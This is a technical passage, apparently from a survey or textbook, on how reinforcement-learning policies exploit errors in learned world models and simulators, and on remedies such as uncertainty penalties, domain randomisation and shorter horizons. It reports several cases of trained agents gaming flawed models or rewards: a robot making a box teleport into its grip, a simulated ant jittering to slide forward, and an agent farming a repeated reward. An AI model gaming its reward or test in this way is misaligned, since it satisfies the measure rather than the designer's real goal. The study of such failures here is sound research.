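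Robotics researchers in 2026 use much larger world models that produce realistic video, but policies still exploit them. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their world model had 1.4 billion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the Doom model. It learned from 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling objects without a fixed task, and the policy then trained entirely inside the world model.

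The policy found at least two ways to lift the imagined box without grasping it. In one, the robot moved its hand into the lifting pose and the box jumped into its grip. In the other, the box slid towards the distant hand as if pulled by an "invisible force". Most recordings of a hand raised in the lifting pose may well have included a box in its grip, which would explain the first error, but Amigo and colleagues do not trace the cause.

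The researchers used the exploits to find where the model was wrong. They ran the exploiting policy on the real G1, where the box stayed on the table, and recorded what happened. Then they retrained the model on the old and new recordings and trained a policy in it again. They went through this cycle seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data each time. The seven rounds supplied 4.4 of the final 20.9 hours. People also explored the imagined world through a virtual-reality headset to look for badly modelled situations.

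This collects data efficiently, because the selection effect that causes the problem also sends the robot to the states where the model most needs correcting. But it requires a real robot that can carry out the exploits safely. A robot hand that closes on empty air does no harm, but the physicists who asked DeepMind's team not to strain their tokamak again would probably have objected to seven rounds of exploits on it.

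The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, succeeded in 1 of 10. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the seven rounds of correction. The direct evidence that the corrections worked comes from videos generated before and after them, which show that the box stops teleporting.

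The effect of model quality is clearer. When Amigo and colleagues replaced the large world model with a small one and kept their own training method, the policy failed in all ten attempts. The same happened in two other tasks with different robots. The small model was also overconfident: when the researchers ran it several times from the same starting point, its predictions differed from one another much less than they differed from reality.

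A better model of the physics would not have prevented every failure in these experiments. In one task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal, and PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting a small reward each time. This strategy was physically possible, and the reward encouraged it. The team used episodes twice as long to train the PPO policy that it eventually tested on the robot.

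### How much harm do the errors do?

A policy that exploits a world model may still be useful in reality. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *PlayWorld*, which compares world models trained on different kinds of data for a robot arm that handles bowls, blocks and towels. Models trained on human demonstrations, which mostly show the robot succeeding, tended to predict success even when the real action failed. The PlayWorld model learned from 30 hours of the robot playing with the objects by itself, including many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

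The team then used reinforcement learning inside the models to improve policies that had learned from no more than ten demonstrations. In several runs with the weaker models, the policy partly switched to actions that made little sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model. Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn useful things from a model along with nonsense, and that the nonsense may do little harm if it concerns situations that never arise in reality.

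That explanation is only a hypothesis, and other results in the same study count against it. In the main comparison, a policy that tried to exploit the weaker model became unstable, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training in the PlayWorld model raised real success rates by up to 65 per cent, but Yin and colleagues still advise stopping early, because prolonged training can make a policy specialise in the model's errors. They also found that random variation in the model's predictions produced more robust policies, as it had in Doom.

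The training method may also have limited the damage. Yin and colleagues froze the original policy and trained only a small network that steered it, which kept the robot's movements close to those it had learned from people. The G1 policy was trained from scratch, with no demonstrated behaviour to constrain it, which would make it more likely to end up exploiting a box that moves by itself.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tried to make exploitation less profitable by reducing the reward for imagined events that look unreliable. They trained a separate network, the detector, to give each eight-frame clip from the world model a score H between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable clips. It learned from examples in which the researchers had replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared the result with the real video. During training, the reward R for a clip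 becomes

(1 − αH) R

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is one of several ways to penalise an agent for relying on doubtful predictions. A clip's visual quality turned out to be a poor guide to its reliability. On 50 clips that people had checked, a standard measure of image quality did worse than chance at picking out the bad ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a simulated set of robot tasks. The policy's average success rate was 48.7 per cent before reinforcement learning, 60.9 per cent after training in the world model without the detector, and 63.7 per cent with it. About 12 of the 15 percentage points gained came from training without penalising the model's errors, which supports Yin and colleagues' view that a policy can still learn a good deal from a flawed model. The detector helped most on tasks about spatial arrangement, where it added 8 points.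 On another group of tasks, it lowered the success rate by 2.4 points at the default penalty, α = 0.3, and helped only when the researchers raised α to 1.

On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts at placing a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand. The original policy succeeded in 27 and a competing method without the detector in 29, but differences this small could be due to chance.

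The formula also shows that the default penalty is mild. At α = 0.3, an imagined success that the detector rates as completely unreliable still receives 70 per cent of its reward. If the intended method succeeds in half of the imagined attempts and the exploit succeeds in all of them, the exploit still has a higher average reward.

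## How accurate must a model be before planning with it is safe?

Every learned model has errors, but some policies trained in flawed models still work on real robots. An engineer would therefore like an accuracy threshold above which planning with the model is safe. The usual starting point is the simulation lemma, which bounds the error in a predicted return when each single-step prediction is nearly right.

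Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that builds its model while exploring. The agent had to decide when it had visited a state often enough to rely on its predictions there. They used the lemma to define "often enough" as enough visits to keep the predicted return of any policy close to its true return.

Write δ for the model's one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states after any action in any state. If the repaired warehouse wall always stops the box and the model gives the box a 60 per cent chance of getting through, δ is at least 0.6. Suppose also that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows the reward function. Then for every policy π,

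|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

Errors in a model's predicted dynamics can make its estimate of total reward wrong by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). A longer horizon has more steps at which a prediction can go wrong, and more later predictions that each mistake can affect. The effect of errors in predicted reward grows only in proportion to the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth as the reason that some methods run their learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

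With a one-step error of 1 per cent and an effective horizon of 10, the predicted return can be off by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10. With a horizon of 100, the bound on the error is 99 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be useful. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that part of this growth comes from the usual proof. The proof adds a further 1 per cent of the total probability to the misplaced share at every step, counting again some that was already misplaced. After 100 steps, that adds up to all of the probability, but at least 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it, or about 37 per cent, is still in the right place.

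Writing h for the effective horizon, their corrected limit is

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For a horizon of 100 the limit is about 50 instead of 99, and for a horizon of 10 it is 0.83 instead of 0.9. Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches this limit, so no smaller one is possible without further assumptions. In their example, the agent actually stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model wrongly gives it a small chance at each step of moving to a state with no rewards.

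### Why a small error can reverse a ranking

A planner uses predicted returns to choose between policies, so the order of the predictions matters more than their size. Suppose each prediction can be off by up to B = 0.83, and the model predicts returns of 5.0 for one policy and 4.5 for another. The true returns could be 4.2 and 5.3. The predicted order is certain to be right only if the predictions differ by more than 2B, or 1.66. Lobel and Parr note that, for the same reason, the true return of the policy the model ranks best can be up to 2B below that of the best policy.

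A large error can also be harmless if it is similar for every planner being compared. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, the planners' overestimates of return for ten-step plans ranged from 2.05 to 2.19. These errors could change the order of two planners only if their real returns differed by less than 0.14.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and colleagues, therefore defines exploitation by order rather than by size. Take two transition models, for example the real dynamics and a learned approximation, and a set of policies. The pair is exploitable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

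J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The warehouse robot meets the definition with walking as π and throwing as π′. Walking scores 0.36 in both reality and the faulty model, while throwing scores 0 in reality and 0.46 in the model, so throwing is better only in the model.

Two kinds of model never rank a worse policy above a better one, even if their predictions are inaccurate. A trivial model gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for planning. An equivalent model ranks all the policies in their true order, even if it gets their returns wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with three states in which the model blends the true dynamics with 30 per cent pure chance. Its one-step error is 14 per cent, yet it correctly ranks a simple family of policies that choose the first action with the same probability in every state.

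### Why some disagreement is almost unavoidable

The central theorem is that any model that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable if the set of policies is rich enough. In the argument, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the true return and the predicted return each have a gradient, the direction in which that return rises fastest.

Suppose x is the probability that the robot cuts close to the end of the wall, and y is the probability that it grips the box with both hands. Near the current policy, the true return rises by 0.1 per unit of x and 0.2 per unit of y, while the model's predicted return rises by 0.2 per unit of x and 0.1 per unit of y. The model is therefore right that both habits help and wrong only about how much. If the robot raises x by 0.03 and lowers y by 0.02, the predicted return rises by 0.004 but the true return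 falls by 0.001, so the old and new policies are an exploiting pair.

The same trick works wherever the two gradients point in different directions, because some change to the policy then raises the return in the model and lowers it in reality. To avoid exploitation, the gradients would have to point the same way at every policy in the set. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the model would then rank all policies correctly, including those outside the set. The proof relies on the fact that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. For such functions, agreement throughout a small region of policies implies agreement everywhere.

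A set of policies is "rich enough" if it contains an open subset, meaning that at least one policy in the set stays in it under any small enough change to its action probabilities. The set of all policies qualifies. The set of near-optimal policies does too, so excluding bad policies that a competent planner would never choose does not help. Small changes to an optimal policy reduce its return only slightly, so every policy in a small region around it is near-optimal, and the gradient argument works inside that region.

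Excluding very random policies does not avoid the theorem either. If a policy must choose one action in each state with a probability of at least 99 per cent, a policy that does so with 99.5 per cent can still change its action probabilities slightly in every direction. The theorem stops applying only when the set leaves no room for such changes, for example when every policy in it is fully deterministic. Even then, unintended strategies are possible, as the robot's choice between walking and throwing shows.

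Neural networks are a less obvious exception, because a network that sees camera images has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible images. It therefore cannot vary its behaviour independently in every state, and the policies it can represent need not contain an open subset. But the first half of the argument still works with the weights as coordinates. If some change to the weights raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, the model is exploitable by that network.

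### How wrong dynamics compare with wrong rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave precursors of both the definition and the theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They kept the dynamics fixed and compared the true reward function with a proxy, the one the designer wrote down. They call the pair hackable if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward, and proved that on any set of policies with an open subset, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it is trivial or ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward.

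Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms, leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

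Allowing random policies makes even the first proxy hackable. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom every time earns 2 by both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the whole house 90 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise earns 1.8 by the proxy and 2.7 by the true reward, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite orders.

The result is more hopeful for a finite set of policies, such as the eight fixed lists. Skalse and colleagues proved that, whatever the true reward is, some non-trivial proxy ranks the policies differently without ever reversing a preference. Their proof changes the reward gradually and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line, a condition that is easy to satisfy.

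This guarantee does not hold when the dynamics are wrong. A policy's return changes in proportion to a change in the reward because the policy's expected visits F to each state and action stay the same. But a change in the dynamics alters F, and does so differently for each policy.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that an imperfect but safe alternative, which always exists for rewards, does not always exist for models of the dynamics. Their example amounts to two rooms with two buttons each. The left button gives a reward in one room and the right button in the other, and the agent is equally likely to start in either. One policy always presses the rewarded button, one never does, and one always presses left. Whatever rule moves the agent between the rooms, the first policy earns the most, the second earns nothing and the third falls in between. Every model of the dynamics therefore ranks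 the three policies the same way, which means that this agent cannot be misled about the rooms, but also that no imperfect but safe alternative exists. Nobody has yet found a simple condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a finite set of policies to be safe from exploitation.

The two-room example also shows that some reward hacking has no counterpart in model exploitation. A proxy that gives reward for the wrong buttons reverses the whole ranking, and no mistake about the dynamics could do that.

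The conversion does work in the other direction. For any exploiting pair, one can keep the true dynamics and construct a reward that produces the same mistake, by rewarding whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the better one. In the warehouse, that would mean rewarding throwing. The conversion is useful for proofs but little help with repairs, because constructing the reward requires knowing both policies and the true dynamics, and the fault in the real system would still be in the model.

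### A safe horizon

If some disagreement is inevitable, its size becomes important. Bhamidipaty and colleagues relax their definition with a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. Such a double disagreement requires the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2ε. Since neither error can exceed Lobel and Parr's limit B, it cannot happen as long as B is no larger than ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the safe horizon:

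H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With a tolerance ε of 0.5 and a one-step error δ of 0.01, the square root is √200.25, or about 14.15. Adding 1.5 and halving gives a horizon of about 7.8 steps, so γ can be as high as about 0.87. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ), gives about 7.1 steps.

The formula also gives the accuracy needed for a chosen horizon:

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Largest one-step error for a tolerance of 0.5 | Largest one-step error for a tolerance of 5% of the maximum return |
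|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.58% | 0.58% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005% | 0.05% |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a fixed tolerance of 0.5 allows the model to misplace only about one part in 20,000 of the probability at any step. At long horizons, the last column allows more error than a fixed tolerance does, because its tolerance grows with the maximum return, which grows with the horizon.

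The loss can exceed the tolerance. The faulty warehouse model's prediction for throwing the box is only about 0.1 higher than for the alternative, so the model is not 0.5-exploitable, or even 0.2-exploitable. The robot still throws the box and loses the full 0.36, because a planner takes the plan with the highest prediction, however narrow the margin. Within the safe horizon, Lobel and Parr's result limits the loss to 2ε, which is 1.0 in the worked case.

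### What an engineer can use

The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, and real models may do much better. Its formula cannot be improved in general, but the proof uses a model that confuses an action that keeps the agent in a rewarding state with one that risks leaving it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured the largest double disagreement in two small examples with γ = 0.9 and a maximum return of 10. It was 0.66 when the one-step error δ was 0.81, and 4.35 when δ was 0.64. The formula's upper bounds were about 8.8 and 8.5. The less accurate model was therefore less exploitable, so δ alone is a poor way to choose between models.

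An engineer would also struggle to measure δ, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data. A single bad prediction about throwing sets δ to 0.6, however well the model predicts walking. The theorem also assumes finitely many states. If the model predicts that a box will stop at exactly 1.000 metres and it stops at 1.001, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1, the worst possible value. Lobel and Parr mention related limits for smoothly varying dynamics, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave extending their own theorem to continuous spaces for later work.

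Many reversals will also be too small or too rare to matter. Skalse and colleagues likewise concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". Under it, a pair of rewards can be hackable because of a policy that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward earns the agent less true reward than its starting policy did. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that correlation might also provide a graded measure of model exploitation.

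Experiments give some support to the theory's most useful advice, which is to plan less far ahead when the model is poor. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short episodes, planned with various discount factors (γ), and evaluated every policy at γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of no more than three steps, and it rose with the amount of data. With γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward, so errors in the modelled dynamics cannot affect its choices. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some model, so the planner has more chances to pick one because of an error.

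However, planning with a shorter horizon makes the agent optimise a different return from the one its designer cares about. In the warehouse, this would make the exploit more attractive. At γ = 0.87, the 20-step walk is worth only 0.06 and a successful 5-step throw 0.50. The robot would throw whenever its model predicted more than a 12 per cent chance of the box getting through the wall, compared with 46 per cent at γ = 0.95. Jiang and colleagues chose the discount factor by testing. They built one model from part of the data and scored its policies in a second model built from the rest. This method came close to the best fixed discount factor at each amount of data.

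*Certified World Models* (2026) reports a similar need for testing in Acrobot, a simulated two-part pendulum. The method calculated how many steps ahead a learned model's predictions stayed within a set error, which was 82 steps for one model and 156 for another. Planning worked best at about half those depths, 41 and 78 steps, and always failed at 164 or more. The calculated limit was a reasonable guide, but using it to choose a depth worked no better than trying several depths and keeping the best.

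Engineers can also test how well a model ranks policies, if they have some policies to run in both the model and the real world. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) proposes agreement with real outcomes as the main target for world models used to evaluate robots. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) ran eight versions of a robot policy in a video-generating model and found that the model ranked them accurately. For each policy, one of the paper's measures takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other the model misranked it against, then averages these differences across all the policies.

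How much an evaluator's score guarantees depends heavily on the measure used. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculated these guarantees for the published scores of such evaluators. In one comparison of four policies, simulated and real success had a correlation of 0.971. With a correlation that high, the evaluator could still choose a policy whose success rate on a task is about 30 percentage points below that of the best policy. The misranking score for the same comparison, 0.014, limits this gap to less than 6 points.

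These guarantees cover only the policies in the comparison. Planning, or training a policy inside the model, keeps producing new policies and favours those whose returns the model overestimates. Nobody choosing test policies before training began would have included the one the Doom agent learned, which stopped the monsters from firing.

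## What keeps a strategy from depending on errors in a simulator or model?

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a simulated copy of it that runs in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved in the required direction. In early experiments, agents trained in the simulator earned a high reward by jittering the robot's feet with motor commands that jumped back and forth between extremes. This made the simulated robot slide forward, but the same movements did not move the real robot forward.

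The reality gap is the difference between a simulator's dynamics and those of the real world. In this case, the gap was in the contact between feet and floor. An agent with information about how real feet grip would have given up the jitter. This agent's experience came entirely from the simulator, so more training there would only have refined the jitter.

To fix this exploit, Lupu and colleagues sent rapid motor commands to the simulated robot and adjusted the softness and damping of contacts until it no longer slid. They knew to run this simple test only because an agent had already found the flaw.

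Training on the real robot avoids the reality gap altogether. The Open Ant robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour with either of two quite different algorithms. But it ground holes in its feet and broke a leg, and a person sometimes had to stop the experiment to untangle it from its cables. Its builders had chosen oversized motors to survive random movements, a safety margin that many robots lack. Most engineers therefore still train in simulation and try to keep the gap from affecting how the robot performs.

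### Measuring the real physics

System identification means measuring the real system and putting the measured values into the simulator. To find the stiffness of the Open Ant's joints, Lupu and colleagues placed one leg on a kitchen scale, pushed it down in steps of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and read off the force. They measured friction by standing the robot on a tilted plate of the floor material, which gave a coefficient of 0.6, equivalent to slipping at about 31 degrees. They took the motors' damping from the manufacturer's data sheet.

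The procedure assumes that the simulator's equations are right apart from their numbers, and that the correct numbers stay the same. Neither assumption was quite true of the Open Ant. The motors in the cheaper version respond one time step late, and the simulator does not yet include this delay. Walking also wore fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed the friction the team had measured.

To see how well simulated training carried over, the team trained 2,304 policies in the simulator, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours. They picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 centimetres per second and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, but the policy fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the robot.

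The simulator was thus accurate enough to produce working policies but not to pick the best of them. Ten minutes is a short test, and some policies got the robot caught in its cable more than others, so chance may explain part of the change in ranking. Even so, someone who had trained thousands of policies and used only the one that ranked highest in simulation would have missed at least five better ones.

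### Training for many versions of the physics

Domain randomisation deals with values that nobody has measured accurately. Before each training episode, the simulator draws its friction, masses, motor delays and other settings at random from chosen ranges. The agent must find a policy that earns a high average return across all the versions. Lupu and colleagues name domain randomisation as one of the usual workarounds for simulator exploits, though they did not use it in their test with ten policies.

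Suppose the programmers vary how often the warehouse simulator checks for collisions, so that the box passes through the wall in some versions and bounces off in others. A successful throw is worth 0.77 and the walk 0.36, so throwing has the higher average return only if it works in more than about 46 per cent of the versions. Below that, ordinary training leads to the walk, even if nobody has noticed the exploit.

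However, if the programmers vary only the weight of the box and the friction of the floor, every version has the same faulty collision check and the throw works in all of them. Domain randomisation protects against errors only in the features somebody thought to vary, and only if the real values lie within the chosen ranges. Wide ranges are more likely to include the real values, but they also make the task harder to learn. A robot trained on surfaces from ice to rubber may shuffle across a floor where it could safely run.

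A robust Markov decision process replaces the average with the worst case. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment, consisting of its states, actions, dynamics and rewards. In the robust version, the designer specifies a set M of possible dynamics instead of a single one. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the objective as

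max over π of [ min over m in M of J(π, m) ]

A robust agent finds the dynamics m under which each policy π does worst, then chooses the policy whose worst return is highest. If the throw works in half of the versions, its average return is about 0.39, slightly more than the walk's, so an agent trained on the average would throw. The throw's worst return is zero, so the robust agent would walk, even if the wall were solid in only one version.

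If the set of possible dynamics leaves out the real ones, the guarantee does not apply to the real robot. If it includes a floor so slippery that the robot always falls over, every policy has a worst-case return of zero and the objective does not distinguish between them. Finding the worst dynamics for each policy is also a second optimisation problem, on top of finding the best policy.

### Caution where the data are thin

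With a learned model, the designer can estimate where the errors might be instead of guessing. The predictions are likely to be worst where the model has seen little data, and the designer can estimate this epistemic uncertainty from the model itself. The estimates matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out before deployment.

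Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a charge for uncertainty from the reward at each imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that error counts. The agent then trains in the learned model as usual, with r̃ as its reward. The faulty warehouse model predicts a return of 0.46 for throwing the box and 0.36 for walking. If walking is familiar enough to have almost no penalty, the robot stops throwing once the penalty lowers the throw's return by more than 0.10. The penalty can also make the value of an imagined success negative, which the multiplier that Chen and colleagues used on doubtful video clips could not do.

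The method has a guarantee if u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough. The return in the penalised model is then never higher than the policy's real return, so the agent cannot be pleasantly surprised by the model and disappointed by reality. The learned policy π̂ also satisfies

J_real(π̂) ≥ J_real(π) − 2λ E(π)

for every other policy π, where E(π) is the total discounted uncertainty that π would meet in the model. The policy that produced the recordings should meet very little, since the model learned from its data, so π̂ should do about as well as that policy or better.

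In practice, nobody has a u that is guaranteed never to understate the error. Yu and colleagues train several neural networks, each of which predicts the next state and a margin of error around it, and use the largest margin as u. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by hand. The margin also grows where the environment itself is random, so the penalty can discourage actions even where the model is accurate.

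They tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. On 11 of 12 datasets, its average score was higher than the same algorithm achieved without the penalty. In another test, the recordings showed a simulated robot called Half Cheetah running, but the agent was rewarded for jumping as high as possible while running. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under this reward. The agent scored 2,971 without the penalty and 4,017 with it, so the penalty did not limit the agent to behaviour in the recordings.

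Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a sharp line instead. They train four networks to predict the next state and measure the largest disagreement between any two of them. If it exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown in that state, and the model the agent trains in changes as follows:

known (s, a): next state from the learned model, reward r(s, a)

unknown (s, a): next state HALT, where the reward is −κ at every step forever

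When the penalty κ is large, one unknown move ruins the score for the whole episode. The warehouse robot would never throw the box inside its learned model, because the networks' predictions differ about what happens at the wall. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their softer penalty, which lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

In experiments with MOReL, the real return rose almost steadily when the HALT state was used. Without it, planning in the learned model often worked well at first, but in three of four tasks the real return could fall again after a few hundred updates, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model.

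The HALT state can also reduce the reward a policy earns, by an amount that depends on when the best policy would first need an unknown move. If this happens after T steps, the possible loss is proportional to γᵀ. At γ = 0.95, that factor is 0.77 for a move needed after 5 steps and 0.08 for one needed after 50. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no other offline method can do much better in the worst case, because the recordings lack the needed information. Their method did much better with better recordings, scoring 3,663 on a simulated four-legged robot with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from random movements.

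Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the MOPO penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the imagined episode at an uncertain move, as MOReL does, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a large negative reward. That would be enough to discourage uncertain moves in the warehouse, where no outcome is worse than zero. Where ordinary steps have negative rewards, the policy could learn to make uncertain moves in order to end the episode early.

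These precautions would not have stopped the Open Ant from jittering, because networks trained on data from the flawed simulator would all have correctly predicted that jittering moves the simulated robot forward. Disagreement between networks shows where a model may depart from its data, but not where the data depart from the real world. Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as the overconfident small model of the G1's surroundings showed.

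### The collapse with a perfect model

Offline model-based methods can fail even when the model has no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. With no uncertainty about the dynamics, the uncertainty penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all become zero, which makes the methods the same algorithm. That algorithm failed on most of the datasets.

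The table compares MOBILE, a later method with an uncertainty penalty, with RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" recordings come from the whole course of its training, and the "medium-expert" recordings add data from a fully trained policy.

| Task and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
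|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half Cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
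| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Half Cheetah's performance dropped little or not at all on two of its three datasets. Performance on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, mostly fell to the level of an agent that has learned almost nothing.

The cause lies in a precaution against model errors. Because prediction errors accumulate, these methods imagine only a few steps at a time, starting from states in the recordings. Suppose the warehouse robot is in a corridor, can move at most one metre per step, and has recordings only of the positions at 0 and 1 metres. With imagined rollouts of three steps, the furthest it can get is

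from 0 metres: 0 → 1 → 2 → 3, stop

from 1 metre: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, stop

The robot can reach 3 metres with a step left, so at some point it tries an action there and learns what follows. Whatever its policy, it can reach 4 metres only on the last step, so it never acts there. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

In simplified form, the Q-learning update for stepping forward from 3 metres is

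Q(3, forward) ← r + γ max Q(4, a′)

and no update ever corrects Q(4, a′). Suppose the network happens to start with a value of 10 there, although no return in the warehouse can exceed 1. With γ = 0.95 and no reward on the way, the value at 3 metres becomes 9.5, the value at 2 metres about 9.0 and the value at 1 metre about 8.6. A single network stores all these values, so raising some of them tends to raise the one at 4 metres as well, and the next round of updates starts from a higher number. The agent learns to head for a place about which it knows nothing except that its value looks high.

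Sims and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple environment with exactly known dynamics, where the agent moves a point around a plane. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When they inserted the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, 0.4 per cent of the states visited in training, the agent learned the task.

Their practical fix, RAVL, trains several value networks, ten for most of the tasks in the table, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

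Q(s, a) ← r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

In states where the networks have had plenty of training, their values are similar, so taking the minimum changes little. At an edge-of-reach state, their values are largely arbitrary, so at least one is probably low, which removes the policy's incentive to reach that state. The table shows that RAVL works about equally well with the learned model and with the true dynamics.

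### When is the model to blame?

The collapse with true dynamics shows that an agent can expect a high return and get a low one without exploiting errors in a model. Sims and colleagues also checked the rewards that agents collected inside the learned models. For Half Cheetah, the average reward per step was 4.89 in the model and 5.01 under the true dynamics, and the averages were just as close in the other two tasks they checked. Yet in one of those tasks the agent's value estimates rose above ten billion. Rewards of that size cannot add up to such values, so the inflation must have come from the value estimates at the end of the rollouts.

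Replaying the imagined actions in the real environment and comparing the rewards step by step can show where a failure comes from. In Doom, the imagined monsters did not shoot but the real ones did, so the error was in the model. On these benchmarks, the imagined steps were accurate, but the agent misjudged what lay beyond them. Improving the model would not help such an agent, and could hurt it by removing the penalty that had kept it away from the states where the imagined steps end.

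Sims and colleagues go further and argue that the older penalties worked mainly by accident, because uncertainty about the dynamics tends to be high in the same places as uncertainty about values. They report correlations between the two of 0.27 to 0.49, which are not strong. They also accept that the learned models on these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere both problems may occur together. In tests on tasks with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results. Their work shows that these benchmarks are poor evidence for model exploitation, but it does not show that model exploitation is rare.

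Ni and colleagues took up the argument from the other side. If trouble comes from value estimates at the end of short rollouts, longer rollouts should reduce it. An agent that imagines H steps estimates the value of its first action as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γᴴ Q(last state)

With γ = 0.99, an error in the last term shrinks to 95 per cent of its original size after 5 steps and to 8 per cent after 256. This does not contradict the finding of Jiang and colleagues that a poor model calls for a short planning horizon, because they shortened the horizon by lowering γ, which made distant rewards count for less. Here γ stays the same and only the source of the estimate changes, from the value network to the model.

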